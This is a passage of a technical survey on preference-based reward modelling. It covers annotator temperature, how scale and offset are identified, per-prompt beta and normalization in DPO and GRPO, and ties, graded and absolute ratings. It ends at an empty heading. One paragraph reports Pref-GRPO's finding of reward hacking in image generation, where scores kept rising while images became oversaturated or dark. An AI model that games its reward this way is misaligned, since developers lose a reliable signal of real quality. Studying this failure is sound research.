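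Once the learner knows which of two responses is better, one label gives p(1 − p)/t² of information about the size of the gap between them, where p is the probability of choosing the better response and t is the annotator's temperature. For a gap of 1, this is 0.42 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.059 at a temperature of 2 and 0.0045 at a temperature of 0.1. A label from the hurried annotator, at temperature 2, therefore gives about 13 times as much information as one from a near-perfect annotator, at temperature 0.1. The most informative annotator would choose the better response about 92% of the time.

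Barnett and colleagues simulated restaurant recommendations to test a method in which the learner picks the annotator whose answer is expected to leave the least error. Each of the 100 runs had 100 questions and 21 annotators, with values of 1/t spread evenly from 0 to 4. The method did better than always asking the most consistent annotator, asking one at random or asking one with a temperature of 1. The learner first asked consistent annotators, to find out which options were better, and then noisier ones, to find out by how much. The simulation assumed known temperatures, a linear reward and one shared utility, so it is weak evidence about real annotators.

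Freedman and colleagues add a penalty for each question and let the learner decide when to stop asking and act. Their planning algorithm did better than methods that ask questions for a fixed period, and better still when it could choose which annotator to ask. They also show how to estimate annotators' temperatures from preference data.

One of their examples shows why the noise level matters. A learner recommends conferences by asking professors which kinds of research paper are more relevant. Application papers have a utility of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. The first conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. The second has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. One professor answers with almost no noise (1/t = 50) and so reveals only the order of the utilities, which isn't enough to choose a conference.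 The order would be the same if benchmark papers were worth 7.5, but the second conference would then be better, with an average of 7.6. Another professor answers with a lot of noise (1/t = 0.01) and could in principle reveal the sizes of the gaps, but chooses an application paper over a theory paper only 51.7% of the time. Learning the sizes this way would take tens of thousands of answers.

### Can data separate noise from taste?

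Economists have argued about a similar problem. In 2010, Fiebig and colleagues implemented a choice model that multiplies each person's randomly varying taste weights by a randomly varying scale (the inverse of the labelling temperature). Many researchers have since claimed that this model separates differences in taste from differences in noise. Hess and Train reply that the usual version has only one parameter to describe how people's taste weights vary together, so that parameter captures every source of correlation between the weights.

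They illustrate this with people choosing appliances. Those who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, either because they like financial incentives or because everything in the model affects them more than it affects others. People who dislike borrowing may want rebates but not loans, which lowers the correlation. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, the data don't show how much each of these contributes.

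Hess and Rose demonstrate the problem with 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between routes that differed in time and cost. They first assumed that people's weights on time and cost are normally distributed and correlated. Adding a random scale to this model raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 307. For one extra parameter, a rise of about 2 is usually significant, so this looks like very strong evidence that people differ in noise.

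They then assumed that both tastes and scale follow lognormal distributions. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so a separate scale can't make the distribution more flexible. Adding one now raised the log-likelihood by only 3, which they attributed to error in the simulation used for fitting. The large improvement in the first test was therefore not evidence of differences in noise, since a more flexible distribution of tastes could have produced it.

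Assuming that people differ only in noise can also distort estimates of the tastes they share. In the same data, the estimated value of an hour's travel was 37.91 kroner in a model with no differences between people, but 8.65 kroner when Hess and Rose let only the scale vary. Annotator models that explain all disagreement by temperature make the same assumption, so they may distort the ratios between utility gaps when annotators disagree about what is good.

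#### A temperature for each group

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group labels by the values behind them, using the annotators' written reasons, an existing list of values or the annotators' backgrounds. Their preference model gives each group g a separate reward and a learnable temperature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_g(A) − r_g(B)) / t_g).

Doubling a group's rewards and its temperature leaves this probability unchanged. In practice, the groups share most of the network. The model adds a learned vector for each group to the representation of the text, and a penalty keeps these vectors short. The architecture and the penalty therefore influence how much the model fits a group's consistent choices with larger reward differences and how much with a lower temperature, so a high t_g doesn't show that the group was careless.

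Parappan and Henao report that their method gives better predictions and better calibration across groups than existing methods. These results don't depend on how reward and temperature are separated, because the predicted probabilities use only their ratio. The method can therefore be useful for predicting each group's choices even if the temperatures don't measure noise.

### Checking commitment with golden questions

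Hess and Rose suggest linking the scale to measured facts or adding a separate source of evidence about it. For annotators, the developer can get such evidence from golden questions, which are comparisons with known answers mixed in with the rest. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses them to estimate each annotator's commitment, a number between 0 and 1. In one version of the model, commitment is 1/t. In another, it is the probability that the annotator pays attention instead of tossing a coin.

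Liu and colleagues recommend test questions that have highly certain answers but look like ordinary questions. The certainty helps to separate noise from taste, because few people would prefer the wrong answer. The similar format makes it harder for annotators to recognize the test questions and be careful only on those.

Questions with a near-certain answer are better for detecting annotators who sometimes answer at random than for measuring temperature. On a pair with a gap of 6 logits, an annotator who pays attention half the time gives the expected answer 75% of the time. In the temperature version, an annotator with a commitment of 0.5 gives it 95% of the time, and a fully committed one 99.8%. At a gap of 2.4 logits, the last two figures become 77% and 92%, which are much easier to tell apart. A developer who wants to estimate temperatures should therefore include some moderately difficult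 questions, although differences in taste are more likely to affect the answers to those.

In their payment scheme, annotators earn a bonus if their estimated commitment passes a test. Because annotators can adjust their effort to the test, the scheme improves slowly with the number of golden questions n, at a rate of 1/√(n log n), whereas the error of an ordinary statistical test falls exponentially. In an experiment on the crowdwork platform Prolific, Liu and colleagues found that golden questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which are instructions to select a particular answer.

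### Giving each annotator one ballot

Another approach avoids comparing scales between people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) fits a reward model for each annotator as a weighted combination of shared reward functions. It sets the temperature to 1 for everyone, so a noisier annotator gets smaller weights. Each annotator's model then ranks the candidate responses, and a voting rule selects the winner. Multiplying a model's scores by a positive number doesn't change its ranking, so more consistent annotators no longer have more influence over the vote. In a proof of concept with simulated annotators, the choice of voting rule substantially affected the outcome.

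If the rankings are accurate, A wins the earlier example by 60% to 40%. But noise can still cause errors in the rankings and so affect the result. Suppose each annotator labels several pairs like this one, and the developer takes each person's most frequent choice as their vote. With 13 labels per annotator, B still wins, because too many of the noisy majority's votes are wrong. With 15, A gets just over 50% of the vote.

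Voting on rankings also discards the strength of preferences. If the 40% who prefer B care six times as much as the others, A still wins the vote, even though B would give more total utility.

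## What happens when temperature differs between prompts?

When labelling temperature differs between prompts, one logit represents a different amount of utility on each prompt. A single beta then holds the policy closer to the reference on some prompts than on others. Developers can adjust the scale for each prompt, but they can't tell from comparisons whether a small score gap comes from noisy labels or from responses of nearly equal quality. Every adjustment method therefore relies on an assumption about the cause, and some methods adjust the scale in opposite directions.

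### Why prompts differ

Some answers are harder to judge than others. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives each response a variation v, which measures how hard it is to evaluate:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / √((v_A² + v_B²) / 2)).

The denominator is the labelling temperature for that pair. Standard reward modelling sets every v to 1, which Sun compares to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. Sun suggests learning v with a second function, but the labels determine only the ratio of a score gap to its noise, so a learned v would depend on how the network generalizes between prompts.

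Some questions divide people more than others. *MallowsPO*, a variant of DPO discussed below, is motivated by this difference. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) illustrates it by contrasting "1 + 1 = ?" with a general open question. Each annotator may be quite sure of their answer to the open question, but their pooled choices still look noisy because they disagree with each other.

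Temperature can also differ because of how a developer assigns the labeling. If legal prompts go to a hurried team and news prompts go to a careful one, the legal prompts will have a higher temperature even if they are no harder.

### One beta, two strengths

Suppose one prompt asks for a summary of a short news item and another asks for a summary of a forty-page contract. Each prompt has two possible summaries, which the reference policy produces equally often, and the better one has 1 more unit of utility. Beta is 0.5.

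| | News item | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling temperature | 0.5 | 2 |
| Annotators who choose the better summary | 88% | 62% |
| Gap in logits | 2 | 0.5 |
| Effective KL coefficient in utility (beta · t) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Multiplier on the policy's odds | 54.6 | 2.7 |
| Policy's probability of the better summary | 98% | 73% |
| Divergence from the reference, in nats | 0.60 | 0.11 |

The policy moves much further on the news item, although the possible improvement is the same on both prompts. This is inefficient if the utilities are right. If the same total divergence were split evenly, the policy would produce the better summary about 89.5% of the time on both prompts, and the total gain in utility would be about 11% larger.

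Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation under the reference policy removes the difference. The standard deviations are 1 and 0.25, so both gaps become 2 and both multipliers become 54.6. The multipliers match only because the reference policy produces the better response equally often for both prompts. If it produced the better contract summary only 10% of the time, that prompt's standard deviation would be 0.15 and its multiplier about 790.

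### Caution or artefact?

Unclear labels can be a good reason to stay near the reference policy. Suppose that for each prompt, the developer has a single label and knows that one summary is better by 1 unit, but not which one. The label is right 88% of the time for the news item and 62% for the contract, so on average the chosen summary is better by 0.76 units for the news item and 0.24 for the contract. The developer should weigh these expected gaps against the KL penalty. The first is about three times the second, close to the fourfold ratio between the fitted gaps.

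The argument weakens as each pair gets more labels. With 100 labels on each pair, the developer would almost certainly know which summary is better in both cases, and both expected gaps would be close to 1, but the fitted gaps would still be 2 and 0.5. Most pairs in preference datasets have only one label, which favours caution, but a reward model also learns from similar pairs. If the data contain thousands of contract summaries, the model may have learned quite well what makes one better.

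The opposite view is that the weak training signal on the contract prompt is an artefact of how people label. Prompts that are hard to judge may be the ones where improvement matters most. Someone who asks for a summary of a forty-page contract probably can't check it, so a missing clause does more harm than it would in a news summary. The true utility gap could be 4 with a temperature of 8, and the fitted gap would still be 0.5 logits. If the temperature is higher because the labelling team was hurried, there is even less reason for the policy to improve less on those prompts.

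If opinion is divided, though, with 62% of people wanting a blunt reply and 38% a gentle one, a stronger push toward bluntness would serve the majority but make the reply worse for the minority, and more labels wouldn't change that.

### What per-prompt normalization assumes

Using one scale for all prompts assumes that they share a temperature. Per-prompt normalization, which divides scores by each prompt's standard deviation, assumes that the spread in utility among responses is the same for every prompt. If the two contract summaries differed only by a comma and their scores by 0.01 logits, normalization would still give a multiplier of 54.6.

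Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified a related problem in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each prompt's sampled group. They studied mathematics questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. When almost all the sampled answers are right, or almost all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives the question more weight. They call this a question-level difficulty bias, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division.

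Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the bias for rewards of 0 and 1. If k of G sampled answers are right, the standard deviation is

s = √(k(G − k)) / G.

GRPO divides by s, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. Its update equals s times a fixed contrast between the right and wrong answers, and without the division it would equal s² times that contrast. In a group of eight with one right answer, s is 0.33, compared with 0.5 in an evenly split group. The lopsided group therefore gets 66% of the even group's weight with the division and 44% without it. The division raises the relative weight of very hard and very easy questions, but they still count for less than questions of medium difficulty.

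This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) attributes the suppression of user groups with extreme pass rates to GRPO's normalization, while Liu and colleagues argue that the normalization overweights extreme questions. Groups with extreme pass rates get smaller updates under GRPO, but their updates would be even smaller without dividing by the standard deviation. The 2026 paper proposes normalizing with each user group's historical mean and standard deviation instead. In its example, every user group has a single pass rate, so historical statistics that match the current ones would give almost the same advantages as GRPO. The change could matter where prompts vary within a user group, because their rewards would then be divided by the same standard deviation.

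On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of the gradient on extreme problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation of 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them, so the extra weight may help a developer who cares most about hard problems.

#### When the scores are nearly equal

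When rewards are 0 or 1, even a small standard deviation reflects a real difference between a right and a wrong answer. In a group of eight, any nonzero standard deviation is at least 0.33. But a reward model's scores can be arbitrarily close together, and those small differences may be errors. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. With larger groups, the effect varies irregularly with group size. In a test with a bonus for diverse answers, the division shifted the probabilities at which training settled by up to 0.19, and trained models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the predicted values.

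*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) describes the problem in image generation. Reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores, and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores amplifies the differences. The paper calls this an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to it. During training, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated with one reward model and unnaturally dark with another.

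Their remedy uses a pairwise model to compare every pair of images in a group, and each image's share of wins becomes its reward. This raised the overall score on their own benchmark by 5.84%, but it doesn't remove the amplification. Four images with scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 get GRPO advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a pairwise model ranks them in the same order, their shares of wins are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are the same. The improvement more likely comes from better judgements by the pairwise model, or from limiting the influence of outlying scores.

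### A scaling parameter for each pair

Other methods adjust the scale when the reward model learns from the labels. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give each pair its own scaling parameter τ. With y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one, the loss is

−τ · log σ((r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / τ) + ρτ,

where ρ is a constant between −0.69 and 0 in the cases of interest. The loss comes from distributionally robust optimization, which trains against the worst case within a limited set. Here the worst case is a weighting of the two possible orders of the pair, and the limit is its KL divergence from equal weights. Before each update of the network, the algorithm finds the best τ for each pair in a few steps, between a lower and an upper bound. The developer discards τ after reward training.

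For any pair, the best τ depends only on the current score gap. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to τ to zero shows that σ(|gap| / τ) must equal a constant determined by ρ. If ρ is −0.5, this constant is 0.80, and τ is 0.72 times the size of the gap unless τ reaches a bound. The gradient with respect to the gap then has a magnitude of 0.2 if the network already ranks the pair correctly and 0.8 if it doesn't, however large the gap. Under the ordinary loss, the magnitude for a correctly ranked pair falls to 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.05 at a gap of 3.

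These constant pulls balance when 80% of annotators agree. Above 80%, the gap grows until τ reaches its upper bound, and below 80% it shrinks until τ reaches its lower bound. This matches Hong and colleagues' proof that the final gap is the log odds of the annotators' choices multiplied by one of the two bounds.

With the bounds of 0.1 and 5 that Hong and colleagues use to illustrate the loss, the gap for the news item grows from 2 logits to 10 and the gap for the contract shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, so the ratio between them rises from 4 to 200. Adaptive scaling therefore makes the policy treat the two prompts much more unequally. They stress that τ is not a temperature, because they want it to be large for clear preferences, whereas an estimate of the labelling temperature would be larger for the contract.

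The main experiments use three simulated robots, with ten random seeds each. The settings were tuned for either the policy's return (its total reward) or the reward model's accuracy.

| Robot | Tuned for return: ordinary loss | Tuned for return: adaptive loss | Tuned for accuracy: ordinary loss | Tuned for accuracy: adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 2,875 | 2,621 | 2,865 |
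| Ant | 2,918 | 3,177 | 2,751 | 3,009 |
| Hopper | 1,325 | 1,692 | 745 | 1,135 |

The adaptive loss did better throughout even though accuracy was similar, so the sizes of the gaps seem to matter as well as their order. But the labels came from the true reward, apparently without added noise, so the pairs didn't differ in temperature. The results support a more flexible loss but don't test how well it handles noisy labels. The adaptive loss also has more settings to tune, and Hong and colleagues searched carefully over ρ, the most important one.

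They also adapted the method to DPO with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Claude 2 compared each fine-tuned model's responses with those of the starting model, and the adaptive version had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO on both summaries and dialogue. A variant with a quadratic penalty on τ won 56.0% of dialogue comparisons against the starting model, compared with 53.4% for DPO. On the summaries, τ was larger for pairs on which annotators had reported more confidence, as intended, but annotators may be confident because the responses differ greatly or because the prompt is easy to judge.

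### A separate beta in DPO

A DPO developer can adjust the scale through beta, which has two effects on a pair. If annotators disagree, it determines how far the policy's log odds move before the labels balance. It also sets the strength of each label's pull, which is

beta · σ(−beta · m),

where m is how far the policy's log odds of the chosen response have moved from the reference policy's. At the start, a beta of 0.2 pulls twice as hard as a beta of 0.1. Once m reaches 30, it pulls only about a tenth as hard. Raising beta for a pair can therefore mean faster learning at first and more restraint later.

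Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, found that the best beta depends on the data. They compared ordinary pairs of dialogue responses with pairs in which a weaker model had written the rejected response. On the ordinary pairs, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the pairs with a larger difference in quality, a higher beta tended to help. They therefore raise beta with the margin M, the score gap implied by the current policy:

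beta_i = beta_0 · (1 + α · (M_i − M_0)).

Here beta_0 is the usual coefficient, M_0 is a running average of the margins, and α is a setting between 0 and 1.

This formula brings the multipliers for the two example prompts closer together. With beta_0 and α both at 0.5, beta settles at about 0.62 for the news item and 0.38 for the contract, so the multipliers become 25 and 3.7 instead of 54.6 and 2.7.

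However, a separate beta for each pair worked badly in practice. Wu and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data and compared a fixed beta, a beta for each pair and a beta for each batch. When 40% of the pairs had the larger difference in quality, the win rates were 29.2%, 16.8% and 34.9%, respectively. At 10%, they were 50.2%, 49.2% and 57.7%. Wu and colleagues blame outliers, which gave some pairs extreme betas. The formula can even produce a negative beta, which rewards the rejected response. With α at 1, this happens whenever a margin is more than 1 below average, unless the code sets a floor.

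Their final method sets beta from the average margin of each batch and filters the data, keeping 80% of pairs and favouring those with typical margins. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the adaptive beta alone raised the win rate from 51.5% to 55.2%, and adding the filter raised it to 57.1%. But a batch-level beta can't correct for differences between prompts, because every prompt in the batch gets the same coefficient. The average margin of a random batch of 64 pairs also varies only an eighth as much as individual margins do.

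#### Opposite adjustments, similar gains

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) returns to a separate beta for each pair. Its method, ε-DPO, mixes the outputs of the current and reference policies to estimate how the policy would rank the pair if beta were slightly smaller or larger. It divides that pair's beta by 1 + ε if a smaller beta would increase the odds of the chosen response, and by 1 − ε if a larger beta would. The average beta in the batch then becomes the starting point for the next step.

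In the exact formula for the optimal policy, lowering beta increases the odds of the chosen response whenever the pair's implied margin is positive. The test therefore roughly checks whether the policy has already moved towards the chosen response, although the token-by-token estimate can give a different result. Pairs that still have the wrong order get a higher beta. These pairs may have a wrong label, two similar responses or a difference that the policy hasn't learned yet.

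Lee and colleagues found that ε-DPO does the opposite of β-DPO and assigns higher betas to pairs with small margins. The higher beta is meant to strengthen the training signal from these confusing pairs, not to treat them cautiously. On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% with ε-DPO, 43.4% with β-DPO and 40.3% with ordinary DPO. The β-DPO figure comes from that method's own report, so the two runs may differ in other ways. Both methods beat a fixed beta but adjust it in opposite directions, so the gains are weak evidence for either account of how to treat unclear pairs.

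### Does any method separate noise from small gaps?

None of these methods separates noise from small utility gaps using the labels alone. For example, suppose a third prompt has a temperature of 0.5, like the news item, but a utility gap of only 0.25. Annotators choose the better response 62% of the time, as they do for the contract. The table shows the multiplier on the policy's odds for each prompt, with the settings above.

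| Method | News item (gap 1, t = 0.5) | Contract (gap 1, t = 2) | Near-tie (gap 0.25, t = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale and one beta | 54.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Division by each prompt's standard deviation | 54.6 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| Adaptive preference scaling | 485 million | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| β-DPO with a beta for each pair | 25 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The contract and the near-tie get the same multiplier in every row because their choice probabilities are the same. Any method that uses only those probabilities, or margins learned from them, has to treat the two prompts alike.

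*MallowsPO* (2024) multiplies the reward by a dispersion index for each prompt, which is close to 0 when people's preferences are likely to vary widely. It computes the index from the entropy of the language model's predictions for the two responses, so the index doesn't depend on which response the annotator chose. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, this aims to avoid overfitting by giving less weight to prompts that divide people.

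Entropy is only a rough guide to labelling temperature. A language model may be very unsure how to solve a hard equation even though annotators with an answer key would all agree. *MallowsPO* reports gains over DPO on several tasks but leaves open why the method works, how to set beta and how to estimate dispersion more accurately.

A developer could also tie temperature to something measurable, as Hess and Rose recommend for choice models. For example, t could rise with the length of the document that annotators read. If annotators choose less consistently between summaries of long documents, this model would treat the whole effect as noise, even if those summaries were closer in quality.

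## Can other kinds of feedback fix the zero and the unit?

Other kinds of feedback can fix the offsets, the unit or both, but each requires a new assumption about how people answer. None of them shows how one person's unit compares with another's.

Two prompts from the previous section provide a test. The contract has a utility gap of 1 and a temperature of 2, and the near-tie has a gap of 0.25 and a temperature of 0.5. Annotators choose the better response 62% of the time in both cases, so ordinary comparisons can't distinguish them.

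### Comparisons across prompts

If annotators also compare a response A to prompt x₁ with a response C to prompt x₂, the likelihood gains terms of the form

σ(r(x₁, A) − r(x₂, C)).

Adding a constant c(x) to each prompt's scores now changes the likelihood unless c(x₁) = c(x₂). Once links connect all the prompts, only one free constant remains. Connecting 50,000 prompts takes at least 49,999 links. The unit is still the logit, so u and t still can't be separated.

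In the running example, the better summary scores 2.3 and the better poem 0.4. If 60% of annotators prefer the poem to the summary, the poem should score 0.41 logits higher, so both poems' scores rise by 2.3.

This assumes that annotators judge answers to different prompts by one standard. Some may ask which response answers its own prompt better, and others which is more valuable, so a perfect limerick could win or lose against adequate medical advice. Comparing answers to different prompts may also be harder than comparing answers to the same prompt, in which case the labels have a higher temperature.

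Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason: the labels are more accurate. If the utilities of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the labelling temperature, annotators pick the better of two random responses 67.5% of the time. If average utility also varies between prompts by the same amount, they pick the better response in 72.5% of random cross-prompt pairs, because the gaps in utility are larger. But some of the extra accuracy comes from judging which prompt received better answers, and fine-tuning doesn't use that information.

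Cross-prompt comparisons still gave better results in the experiments. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 labels, used the models to pick the best of 500 responses, and scored the chosen responses with the "golden" reward model that had supplied the labels. Cross-prompt labels helped most when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality, and much less when each same-prompt pair contained the best and worst of ten responses.

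These results don't show that people's cross-prompt choices would give meaningful offsets. The golden model scores every response on one scale, and pairs with the same score gap are equally hard for it to judge. If it was trained only on same-prompt comparisons, its cross-prompt labels partly reflect arbitrary offsets.

### An option with reward zero

Kim and colleagues discuss an "I don't know" option with a fixed reward of zero, an idea they credit to a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues on why language models hallucinate. Correct answers have positive rewards and incorrect answers have negative ones. If annotators compare response A with this option, the likelihood includes the term σ(r(x, A)), which fixes the prompt's offset. This is like centering on a reference response, except that the reference is the same text for every prompt.

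According to Kim and colleagues, adding a constant to the rewards can affect learning from finite data even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and such anchors are a common response to this problem. They argue that a large constant keeps the policy close to familiar responses, while a small one may encourage unfamiliar ones. But they object that an anchor depends on an externally chosen criterion. Their method needs no anchor because it uses regret (how far a response falls short of the best choice), which stays the same when a constant is added to the rewards.

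Score levels are comparable across prompts only if "I don't know" is equally useful for every prompt. It may be a good reply to a question about a dangerous drug combination and a nearly worthless one to a question about the capital of France. An answer that scores 1 is one logit better than "I don't know" in both cases, but the two answers needn't be equally good.

Adding an "I don't know" option doesn't fix the unit. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", and 75% prefer "I don't know" to an incorrect answer. If "I don't know" has a reward of zero, a correct answer gets 2.20 and an incorrect one gets −1.10, so guessing has a positive expected reward whenever the chance of being right exceeds one third. Doubling the labelling temperature halves both rewards but leaves that threshold unchanged. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is at least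 75% sure has to make the penalty for an incorrect answer three times the reward for a correct one. Kim and colleagues warn that penalties and confidence thresholds need careful calibration.

### Ties

Suppose annotators declare a tie when the difference they perceive, including the noise, is smaller than a threshold δ. If Δ is the utility gap between A and B, the likelihood contains three probabilities:

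P(A) = σ((Δ − δ) / t), P(B) = σ((−Δ − δ) / t), P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B).

The data now determine both Δ/t and δ/t. Dividing the first by the second cancels the temperature and gives the utility gap as a multiple of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 for both test prompts, the answers are no longer alike.

| | Contract | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators choose the better response | 56% | 38% |
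| Annotators choose the worse response | 32% | 18% |
| Annotators declare a tie | 12% | 44% |
| Utility gap in thresholds | 2 | 0.5 |

The last row recovers the true ratio of 4 between the gaps, but only because the threshold is the same for both prompts. If annotators used a threshold of 2 for the contract, their answers would match the near-tie column exactly. A common unit therefore requires the same threshold for all annotators and prompts. Ties don't affect the offsets, because all three probabilities depend only on a difference between responses to the same prompt.

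Some developers deliberately exclude ties. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) offered no "equally good" option because they wanted annotators to look closely for small differences. They also dropped the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero. Those zeros came from disagreement between annotators who each had to pick a side, so the dropped samples couldn't have been used to estimate a tie threshold.

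### Graded strength of preference

Wang and colleagues' annotators also rated the strength of each preference as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). Three to five people judged most pairs. Each pair's strength m is the rounded average of its three most similar judgements, and the dataset has 7,118 pairs after filtering.

Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary loss with two that use m. The margin loss, which they took from earlier work, subtracts m from the score gap d between the chosen and rejected responses. Their own scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by m. The table shows the best-fitting gap when three of four annotators prefer A and all four report the same strength.

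| Loss | Formula | Gap at m = 1 | Gap at m = 2 | Gap at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | −log σ(d) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | 1.78 | 2.71 | 3.70 |
| Scaled | −m · log σ(d) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The margin loss gives the reward the rating scale's unit, because each step on the scale adds about one logit to the gap. If the developer numbered the grades 10, 20 and 30 instead, the gaps would be about 11, 21 and 31 logits. With the margin added, the gap is also no longer the log odds of preference. A gap of 3.70 would normally mean that 98% of annotators prefer A, but here only 75% do.

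The scaled loss treats the strength of a preference as a number of votes. If three annotators find A slightly better and one finds B much better, each side has three votes and the loss is lowest when the reward gap is zero. If the three find A much better and the one finds B slightly better, the votes are 9 to 1 and the best gap is 2.20. Multiplying all the grades by ten wouldn't change these gaps, but renumbering them 1, 4 and 9 would. This loss therefore makes the gaps depend on the ratios between the grades, but like the other loss, it doesn't fix the offsets.

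Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter Llama models with each loss, starting from either the instruction-tuned model or a reward model trained on helpfulness ratings. The table shows overall accuracy on RewardBench.

| Loss | From the instruction-tuned model | From the rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The scaled loss gave the highest accuracy from both starting points, which suggests that strength labels help a reward model rank responses. Accuracy depends only on ranking, so it doesn't show whether either loss gives the gaps a better unit. Models trained with the DPO versions of the three losses scored almost the same on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard (52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points).

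Both losses assume that "much better" means the same to everyone. Cohen's κ for the raw grades was only 0.489, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and removed pairs whose judgements still varied widely. That filter selects for agreement, so the higher figure is weak evidence that people use the grades in the same way.

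A developer could avoid arbitrary numbers by treating the grades as additional thresholds, like the one for ties, and estimating them from the data. Annotators would still need to use the same thresholds.

### Absolute ratings

With absolute ratings, the developer trains the network to minimize the squared difference between its score and the rating. Adding a constant to the scores or doubling them worsens the fit, so the ratings fix both the offset and the unit. Skalse and colleagues prove this for the ideal case, where the data give the exact numerical returns of complete trajectories and those returns therefore have no free constant or factor.

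Real ratings are closer to

rating = a_k + b_k · u(x, y) + noise,

where a_k is rater k's leniency and b_k is how widely the rater spreads the scores. One rater might give two summaries 1 and 4, while another with the same utilities gives them 3 and 4. If a lenient rater handles all the legal prompts, those prompts get a higher offset. Assigning raters at random prevents this, but the zero and unit then reflect the average rater's habits. The ratings also have to be evenly spaced, so that a step from 0 to 1 represents as much utility as a step from 3 to 4.

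Ratings can be enough to train a good reward model. Wang and colleagues trained one only on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and it reached 93.0% on RewardBench, about the same as the best model trained on comparisons from the same starting point (92.7%). They recommend models trained on ratings for filtering data by an absolute threshold, which Bradley-Terry scores don't support.

Ratings can also be too coarse. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Overall, rating differences and preference strengths had a correlation of 0.90. But annotators rated both responses just before comparing them, so the correlation doesn't show that different people use the scale the same way.

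Training a rating model further on comparisons can undo the zero and unit that ratings provide. Wang and colleagues' best reward model started from the rating model, continued with the scaled loss and then extrapolated the change in the weights. Its scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, extending far below the original range of 0 to 4. A developer who wants to preserve the rating scale could keep the rating loss during training on comparisons.

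### Choices between gambles

Choices between gambles can reveal the relative sizes of utility gaps even when the choices contain no noise. In an earlier example, three responses had utilities of either 3, 2 and 0 or 3, 0.1 and 0, and noise-free comparisons couldn't distinguish the two cases. Consider a gamble that gives the first response with probability q and the third otherwise. Someone who maximizes expected utility is indifferent between this gamble and getting the second response for certain when q is 2/3 in the first case and 1/30 in the second. With noisy choices, the likelihood has the usual form, with expected utilities in place of utilities.

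Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between all gambles over trajectories determine the reward as well as comparisons of complete trajectories with known noise do, except that the reward can also be multiplied by any positive constant. The returns can therefore be multiplied by one positive factor and shifted by one constant overall, which is the positive affine freedom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, but they are the same for all prompts.

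The theorem allows gambles that mix prompts, which link the prompts' units. Suppose a draw will give an annotator the contract prompt with probability q and the near-tie prompt otherwise. Before the draw, the annotator chooses which prompt would come with its better response, and the other would come with its worse one. Choosing the contract prompt gains q · 1 in expected utility, and choosing the near-tie prompt gains (1 − q) · 0.25. The annotator is indifferent when q is 0.2, which shows that the contract prompt's gap is four times the near-tie prompt's. If every gamble stayed within one prompt, noise-free choices would leave each prompt with its own arbitrary constant and factor.

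All of this assumes that annotators maximize expected utility. Suppose the second response has a utility of 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, but a cautious annotator gives up the certainty of getting it only when q reaches 0.8. The developer would infer a utility of 2.4. Such errors may be systematic, since prospect theory holds that people value losses and gains differently. Sun and colleagues mention this theory as the basis of an alternative to DPO.

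### Response times

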